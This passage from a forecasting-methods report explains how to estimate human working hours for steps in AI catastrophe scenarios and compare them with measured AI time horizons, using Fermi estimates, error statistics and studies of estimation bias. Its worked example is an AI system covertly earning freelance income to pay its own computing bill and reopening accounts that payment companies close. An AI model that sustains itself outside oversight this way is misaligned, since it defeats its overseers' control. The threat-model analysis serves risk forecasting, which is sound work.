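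This is closer to what an estimator should do for a scenario step. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that the ten professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks. That is about 29 tasks each if only one person looked at each task, so many of the times may still depend on one person's opinion.

The resulting horizons were far longer than in 2025. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take experts 3.1 and 3.2 hours, respectively. Peters's best models, released about ten months earlier, had horizons of six minutes, and he estimated that horizons were doubling every five months. At that rate, horizons would have reached 24 minutes by early 2026, about an eighth of what Lyptus found.

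Faster progress probably explains only part of the gap. Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 5.7 months, slightly longer than Peters's, although the two newest models were above that trend. The rest presumably comes from differences between the studies. Lyptus used more kinds of tasks and different human times, and probably set looser limits on the AI systems. Peters allowed each model one attempt per task, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions in the competition tasks. Nobody has published a breakdown of the gap, so we can't tell how much of it comes from asking professionals.

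The limits on the AI systems can matter as much as the human times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens (pieces of text) per task instead of two million. The human times had not changed, but the horizon grew by a factor of 3.4, nearly as large as METR's factor for the error in a single estimate. An estimator who compares a step's hours with a time horizon should therefore check what limits applied when the horizon was measured.

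### Estimates by language models

A language model can estimate how long thousands of tasks would take in the time needed to arrange one interview. In a November 2025 study of productivity, Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long people would need for the tasks that users gave it, and used these estimates to calculate how much time Claude had saved them. To check the method, Anthropic compared Claude's estimates for software tasks with developers' estimates and with the actual time taken, and called Claude's accuracy promising.

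In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 with actual task length on the log scale, compared with 0.67 for people, according to METR (2026). Squaring these figures shows that Claude's estimates account for a little over a fifth of the variation in task length, and people's for under half. A correlation doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall. Estimates that were always exactly ten times too high would still have a perfect correlation.

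METR had better results when it used a language model to estimate how long work done by AI coding agents would take a person. The model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of people's estimates, with some larger misses, and the correlation was 0.83. But METR compared only 34 samples, and it used human estimates rather than measured times. If people misjudge a task, a model that agrees with them is wrong too. The model could also read transcripts of the agents' work, while the tasks in Anthropic's test came from entries in a project tracker. A scenario step has no transcript, so the lower correlation in Anthropic's test is probably the better guide.

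Murray and colleagues had language models play the part of experts and estimate the same risk factors as their nine human experts. The models' probabilities closely followed the human ones, but their estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities were often much lower. The gap between the human and model estimates of total risk was larger for AI systems that could do harder tasks. The models were also less uncertain than the people, especially about more capable AI systems.

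This combination is bad for estimating hours, because hours are a quantity and the estimates matter most for steps far beyond anything researchers have timed. A model's range could easily be too narrow, and asking the model again won't reveal this. Its errors are likely to be highly correlated, so a hundred of its answers are closer to one opinion than to a hundred separate ones. Murray and colleagues had a human expert check all the models' estimates of AI's effect for implausible ones.

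Language models are more useful for finding gaps in a description. For the example step, a model could list everything the AI system would have to do between losing one account and opening another, and the experts could say which items they had forgotten. The estimator should show the experts this list, and any hours the model suggests, only after the first round, so that their first answers aren't influenced by the model.

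## Calculating hours from component quantities

People who can't judge the hours for a whole step may still know much about what determines them. For example, a freelancer knows what clients pay, and anyone can look up the price of computing. They can use this knowledge to make a *Fermi estimate*, which expresses an unknown number as a product or sum of quantities that are easier to judge. The estimator gives each quantity a best estimate and a range, does the arithmetic, and combines the ranges.

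### Multiplying uncertain quantities

For the example step, the hours equal the computing bill divided by net earnings per paid hour, times an overhead factor for work that earns nothing. The step's description fixes the bill at $120,000, but an estimator without that description would have to guess it. Suppose the best estimates are a bill of $200,000, net earnings of $50 an hour, and an overhead factor of 1.5, which means half an hour of unpaid work for every paid hour. Then

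$200,000 ÷ $50 × 1.5 = 6,000 hours.

These inputs and their 80% ranges are invented. The last column of the table shows how uncertain the estimate of hours would still be if the estimator knew that row's input exactly.

| Input | Best estimate | Within a factor of | 80% range | Remaining factor for the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing bill | $200,000 | 3 | $67,000–$600,000 | 2.7 |
| Net earnings per paid hour | $50 | 2 | $25–$100 | 3.7 |
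| Overhead factor | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75–3 | 3.7 |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the squared spreads of independent errors add up. If the inputs have lognormal errors that are unrelated to one another, and lie within factors of k₁, k₂ and k₃, the result is therefore within a factor of

K = exp(√(ln²k₁ + ln²k₂ + ln²k₃)).

Dividing by an uncertain number adds as much uncertainty as multiplying by it. With factors of 3, 2 and 2, K is exp(√(1.21 + 0.48 + 0.48)), or about 4.4, so the 80% range is about 1,400 to 26,000 hours. The 3,500 hours implied by the North Korean workers' average earnings is well inside that range.

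The computing bill contributes 56% of the sum under the square root, and the other two inputs contribute 22% each. An estimator with only one day for research should therefore spend it on the price of computing and how much computing the system needs.

The range for the overhead factor extends below 1, which is impossible because total hours can't be fewer than paid hours. Correcting this makes little difference here, raising the bottom of the final range from 1,400 hours to about 1,500.

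### Ranges multiplied end to end

If the errors are independent, calculating the hours once with every input at its most favourable value and once with every input at its least favourable gives too wide an interval. In the example, the interval runs from 500 to 72,000 hours, a factor of 12 either side of the estimate. It contains the true value about 97% of the time rather than the intended 80%, because all three inputs are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

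The mistake grows with the number of inputs. If ten inputs are each known to within a factor of two, multiplying those factors together gives a combined factor of 1,024, but the correct rule gives only about nine. The same mistake affects the estimate for the covert campaign in the section on past campaigns, which had four uncertain terms and a high estimate 225 times the low one. If the four errors are independent, the top of the 80% range is only 27 times the bottom.

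Errors often aren't independent, though. If payment companies close accounts more often than expected, the AI system may have to accept worse-paid work and spend more unpaid time looking for it. If these two errors always occurred together, they would act like a single error of a factor of four, and the combined factor would rise from 4.4 to 5.9. The errors could also offset each other, since the system might earn more per hour by being selective but spend more time finding clients. If they cancelled completely, only the factor-of-three uncertainty in the bill would remain. The end-to-end factor of 12 is right only if all three inputs are wrong together and their errors all push the estimate in the same direction.

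### Omitted factors

Leaving out a factor has the same effect as being certain that it equals 1. If the AI system needed a helper who took 30% of its pay, roughly the share in the North Korean case, it would keep $35 of every $50, and the estimate would rise from 6,000 hours to about 8,600. If payment companies also froze a third of what was left (an invented figure), the estimate would rise to about 12,900.

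The estimate has now more than doubled, but an estimator who overlooked both factors would still have calculated an uncertainty of 4.4, because the calculation only reflects uncertainty about the inputs included. An estimator can look for missing factors by following a dollar from the client to the computing bill and asking who could take part of it along the way. They can also ask what has to happen before and after an hour of work for the client to pay.

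Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to check an answer to an estimation problem by writing their own breakdown of the problem. The results suggested that people can learn to write complete and useful breakdowns, but that wrong facts in a breakdown can seriously bias the answer. An estimator should therefore look up published values where they exist and use judgement for the rest.

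### Adding up steps

A scenario's total hours are the sum of the hours for its steps, but adding up the middle estimates for the steps understates the average total. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and an expert's middle estimate for each is 100 hours, with a sigma of 1.05, the value METR measured for its researchers. The middle estimates add up to 1,000 hours, but the expected total, meaning the average over many such scenarios, is about 1,740.

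A step's average hours are higher than its median because the step can overrun by many more hours than it can save. With a sigma of 1.05, a step with a median of 100 hours has an 80% range of 26 to 384 hours, which extends 74 hours below the median and 284 above it. For a lognormal error, the average is e^(sigma²/2) times the median, or about 1.7 times at this sigma.

In *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen call this kind of mistake the summation fallacy, and two of their studies showed that it can bias professionals' time predictions. They point out that we can safely add only expected values. Adding the most likely times is even worse than adding middle values. In this example, the most likely time for each step is 33 hours, so ten steps add up to 330 hours, less than a fifth of the expected total.

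How uncertain the total is depends on whether the steps' errors are related. For n equal steps with independent errors, a common approximation treats the total as lognormal too, with a sigma of

√ln(1 + (e^(sigma²) − 1)/n).

For ten steps this is 0.43, which puts the total within a factor of about 1.7, because steps that take less time than expected partly offset those that take longer. If all the steps are wrong by the same factor, their errors don't offset each other, and the total is as uncertain as a single step. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the logarithms of any two steps' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

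| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the middle estimates | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Expected total | 1,740 hours | 1,740 hours | 1,740 hours |
| Middle estimate of the total | 1,580 hours | 1,270 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 80% of totals fall within a factor of | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 80% range | 900–2,700 hours | 460–3,500 hours | 260–3,800 hours |

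If the steps' errors are independent, the total exceeds the obvious estimate of 1,000 hours more than 80% of the time. Adding up the low ends and the high ends of the steps' ranges would give 260 to 3,840 hours, but that range is right only if the errors are perfectly correlated.

In practice, the errors are usually at least partly shared. The same person often estimates all ten steps, and may be wrong about something that affects them all, such as how quickly the reference worker learns or how hard the opponents search. With a correlation of 0.5, splitting the scenario into more steps could reduce the factor only from 2.7 to 2.6, however many steps there were. An estimator who splits a scenario into 50 parts and treats these shared errors as independent will get a range that is much too narrow.

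The steps are also rarely equal. If one step has a middle estimate of 550 hours and nine others have 50 each, the middle estimates still add up to 1,000. But even with independent errors, that total is only accurate to within a factor of about 2.5, because the small steps can't offset a large error in the big one. It makes sense to get a second opinion on the longest step before refining the others.

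### Experiments on breaking questions into parts

These rules describe how errors combine, but not whether people judge the parts better than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* with 280 people recruited through advertisements in a university newspaper. Some estimated quantities directly, and others estimated components that multiply to the answer. The error ratio is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse if that is larger, so a ratio of 10 means ten times too high or too low. The table shows the geometric means of these ratios.

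| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, estimated directly | Error ratio, estimated from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production in a year, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
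| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Breaking up the question improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities, although the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be chance, and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report roughly a 20-fold improvement for the large quantities, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives an average improvement of nearly fivefold for the large quantities and a rough doubling of errors for the small ones.

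They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. For six very large numbers that people disagreed about widely, decomposition reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 with direct estimates to a factor of 3. For five smaller numbers that people mostly agreed on, it increased the typical error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how decomposition can go wrong. People disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the answer, so the parts were no easier to judge. One part was the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two. Multiplying several such errors can easily give a worse answer than a single guess, especially if the errors are in the same direction. If two inputs are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

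A step of 6,000 hours is small by the standards of this experiment, so an estimator can't assume that decomposition will help. It should help if the estimator knows the bill and the rates of pay better than the hours, which seems likely for the example step. It probably won't help if the inputs are quantities that nobody outside the payment companies knows, such as the share of accounts that fraud investigators will close. The case for decomposition is stronger for a campaign the size of SolarWinds, where estimates run into the millions of hours.

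Decomposition also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who estimated the parts expected 33% to be that close, but only 9% were.

*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* covers working time, which *Judgmental Decomposition* does not. In two experiments, advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to write specific programs, both as a whole and by subtask. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of the students' estimates, which means the students had considered those times nearly impossible. Neither splitting the programs into subtasks nor training in estimation made the ranges more realistic, but a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did. An estimator should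 use a similar procedure for each input to a Fermi estimate, since the product rule can't correct ranges that are too narrow.

### Listing the parts before estimating the whole

A simpler method, which psychologists call *unpacking*, is to list a task's parts and then estimate the time for the whole task. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas) describes a 2004 study by Kruger and Evans in which people predicted how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates than those who made no list. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports that unpacking reduced people's tendency to underestimate times, but worked less well for tasks with few parts.

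Days of shopping are calendar time, however, and Wiese and colleagues note that people underestimate the time until they finish more than the time they will spend working. Unpacking may therefore have less bias to correct in an estimate of working time. Later results are mixed. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no reliable reduction in the bias. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty is due to chance. Much of the uncertainty about a scenario step comes from lack of knowledge, which would make unpacking less useful there.

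Unpacking a task into parts can even shorten an estimate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a page of text. The average answer was 8.5 minutes for the plain question, which listed no parts, 6.2 when the question included adding italics and bold, and 12.7 when it included inserting phonetic symbols, which takes longer. After adjustment for computer skills, only the decrease from the plain question was statistically reliable.

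Estimates also depended on whether the question mentioned an early or late part of the task. When 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date, the average was 58 minutes for the plain question, 74 when it mentioned taking off jogging clothes, which comes first, and 49 when it mentioned putting on the chosen outfit, which comes last. In a third study, mentioning parts that people would have thought of anyway made no reliable difference. Nobody timed the tasks, so we can't tell which estimates were closest. But the results are a good reason to give experts a full list of a step's parts, because two or three examples could raise or lower their estimates.

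Adding up estimates of the parts can also give too high a total. *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019) cites an earlier study in which this method corrected estimates that would otherwise have been too low, but made estimates too high when people would have judged the whole task correctly. In one of the paper's own studies, 381 people listened to a song and a news report, filled in a questionnaire, and then estimated how long each part and the whole session had lasted. Their estimates for the parts added up to about 19% more than the parts had taken, while their estimates for the whole were about 15% too low. These were memories of a few minutes, so the percentages are weak evidence about a year of work. Still, an expert who estimates both the parts and the whole will probably get two different totals, and the more detailed one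 isn't necessarily right.

### The longest indivisible part

The 6,000 hours are total working time, but the estimator needs the longest indivisible part to compare with a time horizon. To estimate that part, the estimator can multiply the planning hours per week by the number of weeks and by the share of planning that depends on remembering earlier weeks. Taking a fixed share of the 6,000 hours instead would be a mistake, because a bill twice as large might double the paid work without doubling the planning.

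Suppose, again with invented inputs, that planning takes four hours a week, within a factor of three, for 50 weeks, and that half of that time depends on memory, within a factor of two. Multiplying these gives 100 hours, with an 80% range of about 27 to 370. A freelancer could reasonably estimate the weekly hours, but the invented experts in the previous section disagreed about the share that depends on memory. If the translator is right that a stand-in could work from notes, that share is close to zero, and the bottom of the range is much too high.

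## Errors that push the estimates in one direction

Averaging estimates from more experts reduces random errors, which partly cancel because they differ from one estimate to the next. It does not remove a *bias*, which pushes all the estimates in the same direction. Suppose 20 experts make unrelated errors with METR's sigma of 1.05, but each also tends to give half the true time. In 80% of cases, their average will be within a factor of 1.35 of half the true time, so it will look precise despite the bias.

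To correct a bias, the estimator needs to know its direction, its rough size, and whether it affects the estimate at hand. The last of these is often hard to judge because most of the measurements come from students, software companies and METR's contractors.

### Optimistic plans

The *planning fallacy* is people's tendency to expect their own project to go as planned even though they know that most similar projects finished late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would submit them. The 33 who submitted before the researchers stopped keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, or 64% longer. The other four still hadn't finished, so leaving them out understates the overrun. Only 30% of the students met their own prediction. When they imagined everything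 going as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, and just under half finished by then.

These are calendar days, and a student who submitted three weeks late may have spent no more hours on the thesis than planned. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) is a better guide to working time. It reviews studies from many fields and finds no general tendency to predict too little time, but the median overrun was about 20% for software projects of at least 100 working hours.

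Part of that 20% may not apply to scenario steps. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that people are more likely to start a project if they have underestimated it, so underestimates are overrepresented among completed projects. Scenario steps don't go through this selection, because nobody has to approve them based on an estimate.

In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, the optimism disappeared when people had to connect their past experience with the prediction. People who predicted when somebody else would finish gave times that were too long. An expert who estimates the reference worker's hours is also predicting for somebody else, so automatically adding 20% could make the estimate worse. It is safer to ask each freelancer how long they took to find their first clients, and how long they had expected to take, before asking about the step.

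### A few very large overruns

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The cost overruns followed a power law, meaning most were small but very large ones were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Schedule and labour overruns followed the same pattern in a subset of the projects.

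METR's lognormal errors allow for some large overruns, but a power law allows for more. With a sigma of 1.05, about 9% of tasks take more than four times the estimate, 0.4% take more than 16 times, and 0.004% take more than 64 times. If a power law started from the same 9% and fell tenfold with each further factor of four (a rate invented for illustration), 0.9% of tasks would take more than 16 times the estimate and 0.09% would take more than 64 times. An overrun beyond 64 times would then be about 25 times as likely as under the lognormal.

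Which curve fits better is unsettled. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an earlier study of 106 projects in which the ratio of actual to estimated calendar time was lognormal, but they object that the sample was small and came from one company. Other studies they list found average labour overruns of 9% to 36%. In one of these, which covered 72 projects, the worst project cost more than six times its budget.

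Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the large overruns may happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part spreads to others. They showed in a computer simulation that this can produce such overruns. The example step has similar connections. If a payment company freezes an account, the AI system may miss a bill, lose the computers it runs on, and then lose its clients. But the step has a fixed finish, whereas a customer can add requirements to an IT project halfway through.

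Rare, very large overruns hardly change a step's median time, but they raise its average and the expected total for the scenario. The estimator should therefore raise the upper end of the range more than the middle.

### Forgotten work and dead ends

People who know little about a project tend to leave work out of their estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 companies that took part in a preliminary study of what the project involved bid on average 70% more than the others. Companies with experience of similar projects bid about 60% more than those without.

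A very low estimate can be accurate. When researchers hired seven companies to complete another project, the lowest bidder predicted only 18% of the median time, and it finished on schedule, in the predicted hours and with good quality. An estimator who gets a very low answer should therefore check whether the expert has forgotten something or is picturing a worker more skilled than the reference worker. To find forgotten work, the estimator can compare the list of parts with the diary or time log of someone who did a similar project.

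Estimates are also too low if they come from people who knew in advance that the task was possible. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment knew that nuclear weapons worked, so they never had to wonder whether their goal was possible. Someone doing a step for the first time also has to find out which approaches fail. Suppose there are five plausible approaches, only one works, and ruling out a bad one takes 40 hours. A worker who tries them in random order will rule out two on average, which adds 80 hours that someone who had read how it was done could skip.

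The size of this bias for real projects is unknown. For the example step, people know that freelancers can earn $120,000 a year, but they don't know whether anyone can do so alone without a legal identity. The North Korean workers relied on stolen identities and paid helpers. The estimator can ask the experts what the reference worker would probably try first, and how long the worker would take to see that it had failed.

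### Counting only successful attempts

METR bases its task times on successful attempts only. abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, explains why this makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. (HCAST is the collection that supplied most of METR's tasks.) People could drop tasks if they were making no progress, and METR mostly stopped them after eight hours. Suppose one task takes people between 1 and 10 hours and another between 1 and 100, with every time in each range equally likely. If everyone is stopped after eight hours, the successful times for both tasks range from 1 to 8 hours and average 4.5, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5. The recorded results differ only in the failure rate, which is 22% for the first task and 93% for the second.

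The size of the bias depends on how many people fail and why. As an extreme example with an invented success rate, suppose 61% of attempts succeed and the other 39% come from the slowest people on each task. If times are lognormal and the successful ones have METR's sigma of 0.78, the recorded times are too short by a factor of about two. METR left the failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but it agrees that treating them as minimum times would increase its task lengths.

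The correction is simple when there are only a few attempts. Suppose three people finish a task in 3, 4 and 6 hours, and two others are still working when their time runs out at 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4.2 hours. If the two failures count as "more than 8 hours", the median of all five is 6 hours. Someone who gave up after misreading the instructions should be left out, because that attempt is little evidence of the task's length. The problem is worse for past campaigns, because most failed ones left no record to correct with.

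The estimator has to use the same convention for the step as for the time horizon. If the step's hours allow for failures but METR's task times don't, the step will look too long. The type of average has to match too. METR uses the geometric mean, and says its averages would be about 25% higher with the arithmetic mean. To compare the step with a horizon, the estimator should therefore use the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. A separate figure that includes failures should be kept for estimating the total labour.

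### Slow workers, large organisations and old tools

Timed workers may be slow because they have little reason to hurry. One critic of METR's baselines compared AI systems with the people METR had timed, whose fitted success rate on 16-hour tasks was 22%. In this comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 was more reliable than these people on tasks of up to 444 billion minutes, which is unrealistic. When the critic assumed that better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of the 16-hour tasks, the limit fell to 36 minutes. A comparison with people can therefore depend heavily on their motivation, though the critic changed only their assumed success rate and did not test whether they would work faster.

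If METR had timed better-motivated people who worked twice as fast, its measured times would halve, and so would the time horizons based on them. A step estimated for the same kind of worker would also take half as long, so comparing it with the horizons would give the same result. The error matters when the step estimate and METR's times come from different kinds of worker. Someone whose income depends on a remote business probably works harder than a contractor on a test task, so the owner's hours may need raising before they are compared with METR's horizons, even though slow contractors make METR's times too high.

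Pay can also distort reported hours. Nobody completed abstractapplic's task in METR's timed trials, so METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester abstractapplic had recruited. Both abstractapplic and the tester earned more if the reported hours were higher. abstractapplic says they were honest but doesn't trust the arrangement. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

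When abstractapplic removed all the estimated tasks from METR's 2025 analysis, the forecast hardly changed, perhaps because AI systems failed most of those tasks anyway. This result is less reassuring now that time horizons have reached lengths for which METR relies mostly on estimates. An estimator who pays for time records should offer a fixed fee and ask for logs.

Estimates based on state programmes can be too high because the programmes' hours include organisational work that the step doesn't need. In the Nth Country Experiment, the total was 1.2 to 2 times the hours excluding writing and documentation, depending on which record is right. Such work could take up a larger share of the hours in a large programme.

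Estimates based on projects that used old tools are also too high, though nobody has measured by how much. Choosing projects from just before AI assistants became common avoids most of this bias.

### Why the longest estimates are usually too long

According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, people predicting how long work will take tend to underestimate large tasks more than small ones, but METR says the times for most of its longest tasks are probably too high. Both can be right, because Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen sort tasks by how long they really take, while METR sorts them by how long somebody thinks they take.

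Suppose several equally skilled workers each do the same task, and each is predicted to take 100 hours. Some have bad luck and take longer, while others finish early. If a researcher calls every task that took more than 100 hours "large", then all the large tasks were underestimated, even though the tasks were identical. Now suppose the task always takes exactly 100 hours but the predictions vary. If the researcher calls every task with a prediction above 100 hours "large", then all the large tasks were overestimated.

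Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies of whether people underestimate larger tasks more. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that they do. Those that measured it by predicted time or budget found little or no underestimation of larger tasks. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, conclude that the pattern is partly a statistical artefact and that studies of real projects can't settle the question.

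Controlled experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the size of the task. In one, people predicted how long they would take to count stacks of paper and were more optimistic about the larger stacks. In another, people had to reproduce the length of time a circle had appeared on a screen. They underestimated 847 milliseconds when it was the longest interval in the session and overestimated it when it was the shortest. People seem to pull their answers towards the middle of the range they have in mind. These tasks were tiny, so they are weak evidence about how people estimate months of work.

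Pulling an estimate towards the middle can be sensible. An estimate of 2,000 hours may be high because the task is long or because the estimator made a large error upwards. If most similar tasks are much shorter, the error is a likely part of the explanation. Suppose the true times in the reference class are lognormal with a median of m hours, and the spread of their logarithms is τ. If x is an unbiased estimate with error sigma, the corrected estimate is

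m × (x/m)^w, where w = τ²/(τ² + sigma²).

This is called *shrinkage*. With a median of 100 hours, a τ of 1.5 and METR's sigma of 1.05, w is 2.25/(2.25 + 1.10), or 0.67. The estimate of 2,000 hours is 20 times the median, and 20^0.67 is about 7.5, so the corrected estimate is about 750 hours, with an 80% range of roughly 250 to 2,250 hours. The original figure is still possible, but there is about an 87% chance that it is too high.

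The next table uses the same assumptions to show how both claims about long tasks can be true.

| | Uncorrected estimates | Corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Typical estimate for a task that really takes 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 750 hours |
| Typical true time of a task estimated at 2,000 hours | 750 hours | 2,000 hours |

Correcting the estimates makes them too low for tasks that really are long, as the research on time predictions found. But an estimator knows only the estimate, not the true time, so the second row applies. In that row, the corrected estimates are right on average and the uncorrected ones are too high.

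An estimate should be shrunk only once. An expert who answers 2,000 hours may already have lowered a higher first guess after considering how long similar tasks take. In that case, true times are scattered around the estimate, and shrinking it again would make it too low. Statisticians call this Berkson error. In classical error, the estimates are scattered around the true time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, finds that one of its results changes if the errors in human times are classical but not if they are Berkson. The estimator should therefore ask experts how they reached their numbers before shrinking an estimate.

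METR's time horizons may need a similar correction, since they depend on the same kind of estimates. METR first tried limiting every task time to eight hours, which reduced recent horizons by 10 to 15%. It also tried adding extra random error to the human times, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to no error. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR stresses that this result is very uncertain, and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% for leading models.

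Correcting only one side of the comparison is therefore misleading. A step of 2,000 hours is 167 times a 12-hour horizon. Correcting both figures lowers the ratio to about 98, but correcting only the step lowers it to about 63, which makes the AI system look closer to success than it is.

### How the reference class decides the result

Someone has to choose the median and spread of the class, and the choice can matter more than the expert's estimate. The table applies the formula to the same 2,000-hour estimate, again with a sigma of 1.05, using invented classes.

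| Class | Median | Spread of the logarithm (τ) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar technical tasks | 100 hours | 0.75 | 280 hours |
| Technical tasks | 100 hours | 1.5 | 750 hours |
| All kinds of project | 100 hours | 3 | 1,400 hours |
| First years of small businesses | 1,000 hours | 1.5 | 1,600 hours |
| Covert campaigns | 5,000 hours | 1.5 | 2,700 hours |

The results differ by a factor of almost ten, and in the last row the correction raises the estimate. A forecaster who thinks AI systems are close to causing a catastrophe could choose a class of short tasks, and one who disagrees could choose covert campaigns. Both could defend their choice, because a step nobody has done doesn't clearly belong to either class.

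None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so using them as the reference class because their times are known would pull every estimate for a scenario step down towards lengths that were practical for METR to test. The estimator should choose the class from the step's description before seeing any estimates, and repeat the calculation with at least one other reasonable class. If the answers differ by a factor of ten, the correction hasn't made the estimate more accurate, and the range should include both answers.

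### Picking one estimate out of several

Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates as the length of the longest indivisible step tends to overstate that length. Suppose a scenario has ten indivisible steps that would each take 100 hours, and the estimates have unrelated errors with a sigma of 1.05. The highest estimate will typically be about 480 hours.

Looking for the easiest route to a catastrophe causes the opposite error, making the estimate too low. If five routes would each take 1,000 hours, the lowest of the five estimates will typically be about 300 hours. Companies that hire the lowest bidder have the same problem. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that bidders on typical software projects with five to ten competitors might add about 15% to allow for it. The adjustment for a scenario would have to be much larger, because the estimates are far less certain. The estimator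 should shrink all the estimates toward their mean before choosing among them, and get a second, independent estimate for the one chosen.

Numbers that an expert has already seen or given can also distort an estimate in either direction. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen had two groups of software professionals estimate the same medium-sized task. The group that had just estimated a large task gave a median of 195 hours, and the group that had just estimated a small one gave a median of 95. Experts who have heard of the one-month level (167 hours) or the 2,000-hour floor may stay too close to those figures. The estimator should avoid mentioning either figure and should give each expert the steps in a different order.

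### Whether the errors have a net direction

The errors don't push the estimates for every scenario step in the same direction. Most of the measured biases change an estimate by a factor of between 1.2 and 2, some upward and some downward, so an estimator can get very different totals by choosing which ones to correct for. Correcting for optimism (1.2), forgotten work (1.7) and missing failures (2.1) would multiply a total by more than four, while correcting instead for organisational overhead (2) and the exaggeration of long estimates (2.7) would divide it by more than five. The corrections also overlap, since forgotten work is one reason for the 20% overrun in software projects.

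The two numbers in a step's description may err in opposite directions. The total working time is probably too low if the estimator adds it up from a list of parts that nobody has done, because forgotten work and failed attempts both add hours. The estimate for the longest indivisible part is probably too high, because the estimator has picked the longest of several uncertain figures and treats work as indivisible until somebody finds a way to split it. A forecast that uses this estimate would then put the danger too late. This presumption is weak, though, because one difficult part missing from the list could reverse it. The estimator should correct for a bias only where there is evidence that it affected the particular source.

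| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Too low | Median overrun of about 20% in software projects of 100 hours or more | Ask about the expert's past projects first |
| Very large overruns | Average and total too low, median little affected | Average labour overruns of 9–36%, with a few extreme cases | Raise the upper end of the range |
| Forgotten work | Too low | Bids up to 70% higher after a preliminary study | Check the list against a real time log |
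| Knowing that the task is possible | Too low | Unknown | Add time for approaches that fail |
| Counting only successes | Too low | A factor of about 2 in an extreme case | Treat relevant failures as minimum times |
| Geometric instead of ordinary average | Lower | About 25% for METR's averages | Use the same average for the step and the horizon |
| Slow or weakly motivated workers | Too high | Unknown | Use the same kind of worker for the step and the horizon |
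| Pay that rises with reported hours | Too high | Unknown | Pay a fixed fee and ask for logs |
| Organisational overhead | Too high | A factor of 1.2–2 in the Nth Country Experiment | Subtract work the step doesn't need |
| Outdated tools | Too high | Unknown | Use projects from just before AI assistants |
| Exaggeration among long estimates | Too high | 2,000 hours becomes 750 in the worked example | Shrink once, and try more than one class |
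| Choosing the longest of several steps | Too high | A factor of about 5 with ten equal steps | Shrink before choosing |
| Choosing the easiest of several routes | Too low | A factor of about 3 with five equal routes | Shrink before choosing |
| Numbers seen beforehand | Towards those numbers | 195 hours against 95 for the same task | Withhold other figures and vary the order |

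## Combining the estimates and stating a range

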